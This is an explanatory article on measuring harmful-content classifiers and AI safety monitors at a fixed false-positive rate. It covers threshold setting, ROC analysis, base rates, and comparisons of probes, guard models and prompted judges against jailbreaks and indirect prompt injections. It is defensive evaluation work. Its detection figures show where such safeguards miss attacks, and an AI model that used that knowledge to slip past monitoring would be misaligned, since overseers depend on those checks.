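# Evaluating harmful-content classifiers at a fixed false-positive rate when benign traffic shifts

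## Scores, thresholds and why false alarms are held fixed

A harmful-content classifier is an automated filter that checks a large language model's traffic for misuse, such as a request for help with a nerve agent or an answer that provides it. Developers run these filters because training the model to refuse is not enough. People keep finding *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

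The classifier gives each input a *score*, which is higher the more likely the input is to be harmful. The system flags every input that scores at or above a *threshold* the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more ordinary questions from people such as nurses and programmers. A detection rate therefore means little without the share of harmless inputs flagged at the same threshold, and comparing two classifiers is fair only when that share is the same for both. Keeping that share fixed is harder when the harmless traffic changes.

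### The classifiers and what they read

The most familiar kind is the *guard model*, a language model fine-tuned (trained further) for this one task. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Llama Guard at Meta by fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that an in-house team had labelled. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the answer is "unsafe", lists the categories violated. Llama Guard 4, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard are more recent examples. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) says that fine-tuned classifiers need fresh data and retraining whenever the policy changes. That is somewhat too strong for Llama Guard, which takes the written policy as part of its input. Inan and colleagues had some success using it with new policies without retraining.

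A developer can also skip the training and prompt a general-purpose model with instructions and the text to judge. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this at Google DeepMind with three Gemini 2.5 models, looking for requests that would help a cyberattack. This method requires a second model run for every request, which can double the cost of serving it if the judge is as capable as the model it checks. It also complicates comparisons, because the judge in their set-up returns a verdict without a score, so developers can adjust its false-positive rate only by rewriting the prompt.

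A *probe* is a far smaller, simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, that takes as input the monitored language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes anyway while it processes text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic estimated that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. But a new version of the model has new activations, so the probe can give different scores to the same text.

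Classifiers also differ in whether they score the user's prompt, the model's response, or both together. A response that explains how to make "winter's breath" gives an output-only classifier little evidence of harm if only the riddle in the prompt reveals that the phrase means hydrochloric acid. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an *exchange classifier*, which scores the response in the context of the prompt. Testers found 2 serious jailbreaks against it in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against an older pair of separate input and output classifiers. Both systems had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so the improvement did not come from flagging more harmless chat. The rate of serious jailbreaks fell by about half, but this estimate is imprecise because testers found only two against the exchange classifier.

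In a deployed product, the input can include a lot that the user never typed, so a harmless user can trigger a flag with someone else's text. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover files, web search results and stored memory as well as the latest message.

### From score to flag

A guard model writes words, so someone has to extract a number from it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the model's raw outputs (logits) for the two label words, here z_safe and z_unsafe, and rescale them so that the two probabilities sum to one:

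score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

A probe's weighted sum goes through a similar function and also ends up between 0 and 1. Services that score several categories of harm at once need to combine those scores into an overall score, and Inan and colleagues do this by taking the highest one.

Tools use quite different default rules to turn these numbers into flags, as *DecipherGuard* (2025), a study of jailbreak detection, shows. Llama Guard flags a prompt if the first line of its answer contains "unsafe", which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 when the model outputs the more likely of its two labels. Perspective API, a toxicity service, flags text if the probability for any category is above 0.5. A filter on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, uses a threshold of 106 because that value kept false alarms on a set of safe prompts to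 about 1%. Only the perplexity threshold was chosen to give a particular false-positive rate. For the other two tools, the rate depends on how many benign texts score above 0.5.

When a classifier scores a response while the model is still writing it, a score above the threshold at any token blocks everything after it. A long harmless answer therefore has many chances to trigger a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's output over neighbouring tokens so that one stray spike does not flag a whole exchange.

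### Counting right and wrong flags

In an invented example, a classifier with a threshold of 0.99 scores a test set of 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless inputs. Each input falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the classifier flags it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 true positives | 200 false negatives | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 10 false positives | 9,990 true negatives | 10,000 |

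The standard measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR), also recall, sensitivity or detection rate | Share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless inputs that it flags | 10 / 10,000 = 0.1% |
| Specificity | One minus the FPR | 9,990 / 10,000 = 99.9% |
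| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | 800 / 810 = 98.8% |
| Prevalence | Share of all inputs that are harmful | 1,000 / 11,000 = 9.1% |

The TPR uses only the harmful row, and the FPR uses only the harmless row. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on how many harmful and harmless inputs the tester chose to include.

Moving the threshold changes both rates together. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. Four points on the curve for the same classifier might look like this.

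| Threshold | False positives | FPR | True positives | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.01% | 550 | 55% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.1% | 800 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 1% | 920 | 92% |
| 0.50 | 500 | 5% | 970 | 97% |

Random scores give a diagonal line, with both rates equal. A better classifier has a curve that climbs more steeply at the left end, where false alarms are few. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This measures how well the scores rank harmful inputs above harmless ones, but it is a poor guide to performance at any single threshold.

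### Two things called calibration

*Threshold calibration* means choosing the threshold that gives a target false-positive rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), for example, sets each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of the same 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) write the same rule as a quantile. For a target rate α, the threshold is the score below which a share 1 − α of the harmless sample falls.

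A classifier has good *probability calibration* if its scores behave as probabilities, so that nine in ten inputs with a score of 0.9 are harmful. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. Liu and colleagues measured ECE for nine guard models on twelve datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, and most predictions from several models had confidence above 90%. More recently, *Safety-Flag* (2026) reported an average ECE of 13% for dedicated guards and 20.5% for general-purpose models. Two of those guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, still missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items, respectively.

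A classifier can do well on one kind of calibration and badly on the other. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides every logit by the same constant. This changes the probabilities but not their order, so once the developer resets the threshold to flag 1% of the control sample, the classifier flags the same inputs as before. *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that such fixes improve probabilities on average but guarantee nothing about the false-positive rate at a particular threshold.

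The probability that an input with a given score is harmful also depends on prevalence. Suppose 90% of inputs that score 0.9 are harmful in a test set that is half harmful. If the classifier is then used on traffic in which one input in 10,000 is harmful, with everything else unchanged, only about 0.09% of inputs with that score are harmful. The false-positive rate at the threshold does not change.

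### Why the false-positive rate is the constraint

Now put the classifier from the tables on live traffic of 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful.

| Threshold | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 55 | about 100 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 80 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.90 | 92 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.50 | 97 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |

At the threshold of 0.99, precision was 98.8% on the test set and is now 7.4%. The classifier is the same, and so are its TPR of 80% and its FPR of 0.1%. With π for prevalence, the general relation is:

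precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

When harm is this rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Perfect detection at an FPR of 0.1% would raise precision only from 7.4% to 9.1%. Cutting the FPR to 0.01% while still catching 80 of the 100 would raise it to 44%. At an FPR of 1%, even a classifier that catches everything would have a precision below 1% on this traffic.

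People tend to overlook this, a mistake psychologists call the *base-rate fallacy*. How much it matters depends on what counts as harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) cites public chat data to put malicious queries at roughly 8% of real-world traffic, and at that level a mediocre false-positive rate is tolerable. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of misbehaving AI agents, the language-model judge detects 95.4% of bad runs with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. At a prevalence of 8.1%, about 60% of its alerts are correct, but at a prevalence of one in 10,000, only about one in 590 would be. A classifier for a narrow danger such as biological weapons is likely to face a prevalence much closer to one in 10,000 than to 8%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, handles the uncertainty about prevalence sensibly. It reports precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%, using the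 pessimistic ends of the error bars on the detection and false-positive rates.

Precision is awkward to hold constant because prevalence is usually unknown and can change from week to week. If the harmful exchanges doubled to 200 a day, precision at the 0.99 threshold would rise to about 14% with no change in the classifier. The FPR and the daily load of about 1,000 false flags would stay the same. Two classifiers with the same FPR produce the same number of false flags on the same traffic, so they can be compared by their TPR.

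This holds only while the harmless inputs stay similar. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted judge, flagged 0.3% of ordinary short coding prompts and 14.09% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. A false-positive rate depends on the population of harmless inputs, so a shift towards more security questions would raise it even if the threshold stayed the same.

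### What a false flag costs

If the system refuses, a person with a legitimate question gets no answer. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) gives the example of a classifier wrongly flagging 10% of benign queries, which would degrade a service for millions of users. Some developers try to reduce this harm. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting suspicious requests to a less capable model, though the company's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that a customer may lose access for a time while it reviews the activity.

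A developer may still decide to accept a high false-positive rate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block requests that were probably benign, as a safety margin against missing dangerous ones. The company also launched the same model with almost all biology questions blocked, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier later cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. A comparison at a fixed false-positive rate can use a high rate, as long as it is the same for both classifiers.

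In a two-stage system, wrongly escalating an exchange does much less harm than wrongly refusing it. A false flag at the first stage uses some extra computing time, so the developer can set a far lower threshold there. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system as a whole refused 0.05%. On a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals.

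Human review takes staff time. *ConformalGuard* describes an email filter with an FPR of 1% that sends 500 legitimate messages to analysts every day. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on detecting malicious computer commands, reports far more false positives than expected and warns that so many can hide the true alerts. It still recommends accepting the extra false alarms and having analysts sift them, because a missed attack is worse. Whether analysts can keep up depends on the rate. At five minutes a flag, the 1,000 false flags a day in the example above would occupy about ten full-time reviewers, and an FPR of 1% would require about a hundred.

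## Comparing classifiers at the same false-positive rate

Suppose a developer tests two classifiers at their default thresholds. Classifier A catches 90% of harmful inputs and flags 5% of harmless ones. Classifier B catches 80% and flags 1%. A catches more harmful inputs, but it also flags five times as many harmless ones. To compare them fairly, the developer raises A's threshold until it flags only 1% of harmless inputs, then counts how many harmful inputs it still catches.

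Someone who has only the published rates cannot do that count, but can estimate the result by assuming that A's scores follow two normal distributions (bell curves) of equal spread, with a lower mean for harmless inputs and a higher mean for harmful ones. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless inputs is then 1.645 standard deviations above the harmless mean. Because A catches 90% of harmful inputs at that threshold, the threshold is also 1.282 standard deviations below the harmful mean, so the two means are about 2.93 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs is 2.326 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and therefore about 0.60 below the harmful mean. At that threshold, A would catch about 73% of harmful inputs.

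So at an FPR of 1%, A catches 73% and B catches 80%. The same calculation for B gives about 94% at an FPR of 5%, where A catches 90%. B is better at both rates, and A looked better only because its default threshold flagged more content, both harmful and benign.

Published comparisons still report classifiers at different false-positive rates. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks, reports a rate of 1.6% for its own system, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. On one target model, its system detects 93.9% of attacks and the best rival detects 72.0%, but some of that gap could come from the different thresholds. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejects 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two other detectors, GradSafe and JBShield, reject three and one. The paper sensibly attributes the low figures to more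 permissive rules rather than better guardrails, but these figures don't show which detector would catch the most attacks at an equal false-positive rate.

### What the usual measures hide

*Accuracy* is the share of all inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Both depend on the threshold and, like precision, on the mix of harmful and harmless inputs in the test set. Changing that mix alone can change whether A or B scores higher.

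| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at default thresholds, half the inputs harmful | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy at default thresholds, 1% harmful | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| F1 at default thresholds, half harmful | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| F1 at default thresholds, 1% harmful | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| AUROC | 0.981 | 0.987 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 73% | 80% |

When 1% of inputs are harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Accuracy can also improve while detection at a strict threshold gets worse, as *Reasoning's Razor* reports for language models that reason before they judge a text.

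AUROC, which uses no threshold, ranks A and B correctly because score distributions of equal spread give ROC curves that never cross. Real score distributions often have unequal spreads. Two more invented classifiers, C and D, both give harmless inputs scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. C's scores for harmful inputs have a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. D's scores for harmful inputs have a higher mean, 2.8, but a standard deviation of 1.8, so D gives very high scores to blatant cases and low scores to many others.

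| FPR | TPR of C | TPR of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 44% |
| 1% | 44% | 60% |
| 5% | 76% | 74% |
| 10% | 87% | 80% |
| 20% | 96% | 86% |

The ROC curves for C and D cross at an FPR of about 4%. C has the higher AUROC (0.96 against 0.91), but a developer who can accept only 1% false alarms would catch far more misuse with D. C is the better choice for a low-compute first filter that passes 20% of traffic to a second check. An average over many kinds of attack can hide a similar problem. Tehabsim and colleagues found attack families with a high AUROC but a low TPR at the threshold in use.

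*Partial AUROC* is the area under the ROC curve over a limited range of low FPRs. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average TPR over that range. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on privacy attacks, reports partial AUROC alongside TPR at a low FPR and argues that partial AUROC is more stable. But the choice of range can change which classifier scores higher. For FPRs from 0 to 5%, D's average TPR is about 66% and C's is 57%. When the range extends to 20%, C averages 81% and D 77%.

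The TPR at a stated FPR is the most direct measure for a developer choosing a classifier, provided the stated rate is close to the one the developer will use. It doesn't measure performance at other rates, and it can be unstable because only the few highest-scoring harmless inputs determine the threshold. Reporting the TPR at two or three FPRs, along with the full ROC curve, provides most of the information that a single figure omits.

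### The argument from security research

Computer security researchers have long judged detectors at low false-positive rates. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* for doing the same in machine-learning privacy. Tehabsim and colleagues cite that argument to support the same practice for jailbreak detectors. A *membership inference attack* tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The simplest version guesses "yes" when the model's error on the record is low.

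Against an image classifier, this simple attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced test set. But when Carlini and colleagues checked the 1% of images that the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right on only 48% of them. It did no better than random guessing at any FPR below 20%, and at 0.1% it found no members. Its AUROC did not reflect this because more than half of the area came from FPRs above 50%, where no attacker would operate.

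They also describe a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses on everyone else. It would seriously breach those people's privacy, but its AUROC would be about 0.51, lower than the weak attack's. They recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes to make the low rates visible, and optionally reporting the TPR at a fixed rate such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Later work adopted this practice. For example, *ImpMIA* (2025) describes an attack that looks competitive by AUROC but fails at low FPRs.

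Only part of this argument applies to harmful-content classifiers. An attack succeeds even if it exposes only one training record in a thousand, but a safety filter that catches one harmful request in a thousand is useless. In both problems, false alarms are harmful enough that the part of the ROC curve with high false-positive rates is irrelevant.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that TPR at a low FPR does not account for how rare training-set members usually are. Prevalence affects precision, but it does not change how two classifiers rank, because at the same FPR and prevalence the one with the higher TPR also has the higher precision.

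The FPR may not be the right thing to hold fixed. When misses are worse than false alarms, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends fixing a very low miss rate and comparing how many negatives each method classifies correctly. By that standard, C is much better than D. To catch 99% of harmful inputs, C has to flag 37% of harmless ones, while D has to flag 92%. Both rates are too high for a filter that refuses requests, which is why most developers of such filters start from the FPR.

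Carlini and colleagues based their own attack on the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*. Under this lemma, the best test at a fixed FPR flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio, which is an input's probability among positives divided by its probability among negatives. Ranking inputs by this ratio is best at every FPR. So if the curves of two classifiers cross, neither ranks inputs this way, and a third classifier could in principle do at least as well as the better of the two at every FPR.

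### Probes against language-model monitors

In the results of *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), the ranking of classifiers changes with the measure. The team trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do significant harm, a broader category than misuse that includes, for example, an anxious patient asking for medical advice. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples, using activations from layer 31 of the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B. For comparison, they prompted or fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to do the same job. The test data came from six other datasets, each half high-stakes and half low-stakes.

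The best probes had a mean AUROC a little above 0.91, about level with monitors of 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using roughly a millionth of the computation. At an FPR of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues identify that monitor, in a summary of the work, as the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama. The prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama had a lower mean AUROC than the probes but a higher TPR at 1%, much like D against C. The size of the AUROC gaps is uncertain because the appendices give two different sets of values for the prompted models.

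McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the monitors could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest using a probe as a first filter, at an FPR of 20–40%, with a larger model checking what it flags. They found that 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the probe's mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97, higher than that of any prompted monitor. Because these are AUROC figures, they do not show whether the retrained probe would also outperform those monitors at a 1% FPR.

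The 1% figures are based on few harmless inputs. One of the six test sets has 86 conversations, of which about 43 are low-stakes, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of more than 2%. Confidence intervals would help, but the figures also depend on which inputs the tester used to find the threshold.

### Oracle thresholds and preset thresholds

One way to measure TPR at 1% FPR is to set the threshold so that 1% of the test set's own harmless inputs score above it. This is an *oracle threshold*, because it relies on test data that a developer would not have before deployment. The FPR is then 1% by construction, apart from rounding. McKenzie and colleagues appear to have used this method, reading the TPR off each dataset's ROC curve.

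The alternative is to set the threshold beforehand. Tehabsim and colleagues write this protocol out formally. They use one harmless sample, C, to find the threshold τ for a target rate α, and a separate harmless sample, B, to measure what happens at that threshold:

realised FPR = (number of inputs in B with a score above τ) / (number of inputs in B)

They then report the TPR at τ next to the realised FPR, which may be well above or below α.

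Results at an oracle threshold show how well the scores separate these particular harmful and harmless inputs when the threshold is set correctly, which is useful to a researcher who wants to know which of two designs ranks inputs better. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a classifier needs the results at a preset threshold, because they show what a developer would have got by choosing the threshold before seeing the traffic.

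Results from preset thresholds are harder to compare, because two classifiers with the same target rate can have different actual false-positive rates. Suppose the developer sets both A and B to 1% on ordinary chat and then tests them on other traffic. A still flags 1% of the harmless inputs and catches 73% of the harmful ones, while B flags 3% and catches 90%. If B's ROC curve is the one from the start of this section, B would catch 80% at an FPR of 1%, so only 7 points of its 17-point lead come from better ranking. But the oracle figures alone would not show that B's false-positive rate tripled. Reporting both results takes little extra work, since both use the same scores.

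Some testers go further and choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test data. This method uses the labels of both harmful and harmless inputs, and it doesn't hold either error rate fixed.

### Fomin's comparison of prompt-attack detectors

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much a result can change depending on the test data and on whether classifiers are compared at the same false-positive rate. The study covers 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a hidden password, and *indirect prompt injections*, which are instructions planted in material such as emails that an AI system reads on a user's behalf. The main classifier is a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

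The probe had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the pooled data and tests on the remaining fifth. Fomin then held out each dataset in turn, training the probe on the others and testing it on the one held out. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The likely reason is that many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe that recognises the format of an email collection can label every email in it correctly without detecting any attack. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Some of the fall may also come from pooling scores across probes. Leaving out a different dataset each time produces a different probe, and pooling lowers the AUROC if the probes' scores are on different scales.

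Fomin next compared the probe with three existing tools: Prompt Guard 2 (a small classifier from Meta), Llama Guard 3, and Llama-3.1-8B prompted as a judge. The main comparison uses each tool's natural operating point, with FPRs from 0.4% to 6.8%. In an appendix, Fomin resets the probe's threshold to match the FPR of each existing tool. The table shows both comparisons, with all figures in percent.

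| Classifier | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, default threshold | 6.8 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 |
| Probe, matched | 0.4 | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| Probe, matched | 3.0 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| Llama as judge | 4.4 | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 31.8 |
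| Probe, matched | 4.4 | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.4 |

At default thresholds the probe is well ahead of Prompt Guard 2 on jailbreaks and indirect injections, but at an FPR of 0.4% it is well behind on both and keeps a lead only on plain harmful requests. This contradicts the claim in the paper's list of contributions that probes lead all three tools on indirect attacks at a matched FPR. The claim holds against Llama Guard and the judge, where the probe's advantage on indirect injections barely shrinks. Llama Guard remains much better than the probe at recognising plain harmful requests.

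The matched thresholds seem to come from the same harmless datasets on which Fomin reports the FPR, which would make them oracle thresholds. Fomin adjusts only the probe's threshold, so the table cannot show how Prompt Guard 2 would do at a 3% FPR. The FPR is also an average over five very different sources. At its default threshold, the probe flags 0.4% of the instructions in the Dolly dataset and 17.4% of the Enron emails. A different mix of harmless data would have given different matched thresholds and possibly a different winner.

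No single default threshold would have suited all the datasets. The threshold with the best F1 was 0.01 for two datasets and 0.73 for another. In a separate test, a dedicated injection detector called Deepset caught 99.8% of harmful requests, but that rate means very little because Deepset also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

### When no threshold gives the target rate

Some classifiers give many inputs exactly the same score. For example, a judge might rate each input from 1 to 10 and, out of 10,000 harmless inputs, give 60 a 10 and 140 a 9. Flagging only the 10s gives an FPR of 0.6%, and flagging the 9s as well gives 2.0%, so no threshold gives 1%.

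When scores are tied, small differences in the threshold rule can also change the false-positive rate. The score at the 99th percentile of this sample is 9. Flagging every score of 9 or higher gives a false-positive rate of 2.0%, while flagging only scores above 9, as Tehabsim and colleagues do, gives 0.6%. Unless the tester checks the resulting rate, one classifier in a comparison labelled "1% FPR" could produce more than three times as many false alarms as another.

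The simplest remedy is to keep the judge at 0.6% and move the other classifier's threshold to match. Another is to flag every input that scores 10 and a random 2 in 7 of those that score 9. The expected FPR is then 0.6% + 2/7 × 1.4% = 1%. If the judge catches 50% of harmful inputs at a threshold of 10 and 70% at a threshold of 9, the randomised version catches 50% + 2/7 × 20%, or about 56%. On the ROC plot this is a point on the straight line between the two real thresholds, so the tester can compute it without drawing any random numbers. Randomising is fine for a comparison on paper but a poor way to run a product, because the same question could pass one day and fail the next, and an attacker whose prompt scored 9 could send it again.

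A judge that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" gives a single point on the plot, and rewording its prompt can move that point a long way. Fomin tested the Llama judge with four prompts on 10,054 inputs, a mix of indirect injections and harmless texts.

| Judge's instructions | FPR | TPR on indirect injections |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request to classify | 1.4% | 11.0% |
| Mentions indirect injection | 0.5% | 23.5% |
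| Includes three worked examples | 3.5% | 46.0% |
| Casts the judge as a security analyst | 18.9% | 93.0% |

The security analyst prompt had the highest TPR but flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so prompts can't be compared on TPR alone. The basic prompt is a bad one, since the prompt that mentions indirect injection detects more attacks with fewer false alarms. Randomly assigning 30% of inputs to the prompt with worked examples and the rest to the one that mentions injection would match the basic prompt's FPR of 1.4% and catch about 30% of attacks, nearly three times as many. A comparison with one untuned prompt is therefore weak evidence of what the judge can do. Fomin considers the prompt with worked examples the best usable one. At its FPR of 3.5%, the probe caught 68.2% of attacks and the judge caught 46.0%.

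Fomin writes that such a judge cannot be smoothly thresholded, but this is true only of its written verdicts. McKenzie and colleagues got a continuous score, and so a full ROC curve, by giving the model two possible answers, one for high stakes and one for low, and comparing the model's probabilities for each. This works even when the model would have refused to answer, but it requires access to those probabilities.

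Models retrained to refuse harmful requests are harder to compare this way because they produce no detection score. *SafeDream* (2026) counts a refusal as a detection and notes that this gives such models a natural advantage on FPR, since they rarely refuse harmless conversations. The study runs the other classifiers at their default thresholds. For a fair comparison, a tester would set each classifier's threshold to match the refusing model's FPR.

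The classifiers' false-positive rates must also use the same unit, either turns or conversations. *SafeDream* flags a conversation as soon as any check flags a turn. If a classifier has an FPR of 1% per turn and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless conversations that last 20 turns. An FPR of 1% per conversation would be a much stricter limit.

When several classifiers run side by side and the system blocks an input if any of them flags it, the combined FPR can be higher than that of each classifier. Two classifiers at 1% each have a combined FPR between 1%, if they flag the same harmless inputs, and 2%, if they never overlap. Ten have a combined FPR between 1% and 10%, or about 9.6% if their errors are independent. Comparing such a system with a single classifier at 1% therefore favors the system. Setting each of the ten to 0.1% guarantees a combined FPR of at most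 1%, but if their false alarms overlap, the rate falls below 1% and the system misses some harmful inputs it could have caught. A better method is to measure the FPR of the whole system and adjust the thresholds until it reaches 1%.

Many combinations of thresholds give the same combined FPR but different TPRs. A tester who tries them all and reports the best has tuned the system on the test's harmful inputs, an advantage the single classifier did not have. Choosing the combination on separate data avoids this.

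If a two-stage system blocks an input only when both stages flag it, the combined FPR cannot exceed that of the stage with the lower FPR. The rate to match is the final refusal rate, as in the tests by Cunningham and colleagues.

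## Setting the threshold from harmless control samples

A developer who wants to set a threshold before testing needs a *control sample*, a set of harmless inputs to score in advance.

### The procedure

1. Choose the population of harmless inputs to which the target rate will apply, such as opening messages to a general chatbot.
2. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
3. Divide the inputs at random into three sets: one for training the classifier, one for setting the threshold (the control sample) and one for testing.
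4. Score all n inputs in the control sample with the finished classifier.
5. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the target false-positive rate, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
6. Freeze that score as the cut-off and flag only inputs that score strictly above it. This is the same as putting the threshold just above the k-th score.
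7. Run the classifier on the test set and report the share of harmless inputs it flags, next to the TPR.

Statisticians call a score picked out by its rank an *order statistic*.

The three sets must stay separate because a classifier tends to score its own harmless training examples lower than fresh ones, so a threshold set on training data would be too low. The same applies to anything else the developer fits to data. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector for images altered to fool an image classifier. The detector rescales two raw scores and then combines them. They fit the rescaling on one harmless set and the threshold on another. With 5,000 images for setting the threshold and 5,000 for testing, a 5% target gave a measured false-positive rate of 5.58%, a difference that chance could explain.

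Duplicates can undo this separation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports that in a public dataset for predicting when a model will refuse, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. Of these, 52 were in the part used to set thresholds. Duplicates within the control sample are a separate problem, because forty rewordings of one question count as forty inputs but carry little more information than one. Removing them slightly changes the population. If a tenth of real messages are the same greeting, the false-positive rate measured after removal applies to distinct messages, not to all messages.

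The developer also has to score the same unit that is used to define the target rate. To limit false alarms per conversation, the developer takes the highest score from any turn in each harmless conversation, then sorts these scores. Gao does this for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, by treating ten attempts at one task as a single unit. The method needs no assumption about whether errors on different turns are independent.

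### Why the rule holds the average rate

Suppose the control sample has 999 inputs and the target is 1%. Then k = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the cut-off is the 990th-lowest control score, and nine control scores lie above it. If a new harmless input is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks in the combined set. Its score exceeds the cut-off only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

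For any n, the new input has to rank in the top n + 1 − k of n + 1, so

P(flag) ≤ (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The second inequality holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α).

The "+ 1" counts the new input, and omitting it can noticeably raise the false-positive rate when the sample is small. With 100 control inputs and a 1% target, a developer might let one control score lie above the cut-off, since one in 100 is 1%. But a new harmless input then has a 2 in 101 chance of being flagged, about double the target. The rule above puts the cut-off at the highest control score, which lowers the chance to 1 in 101. With 10,000 control inputs, omitting the "+ 1" gives a rate of 1.01%, so the correction hardly matters.

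The argument relies on *exchangeability*, which means that the joint distribution of the control scores and the new score does not depend on the order in which they are listed. Independent random draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed log. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the classifier, so the 1% false-positive rate holds even for a useless classifier. Exchangeability fails if the harmless traffic has changed since the developer collected the control sample.

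The average false-positive rate can only change in steps of 1/(n + 1). With 200 control inputs, each step is about 0.5%, so targets of 1% and 1.4% give the same threshold. If the target is smaller than one step, k is larger than n and there is no kth score. Yun and colleagues then set the threshold to infinity, so the detector flags nothing. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 control inputs, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999.

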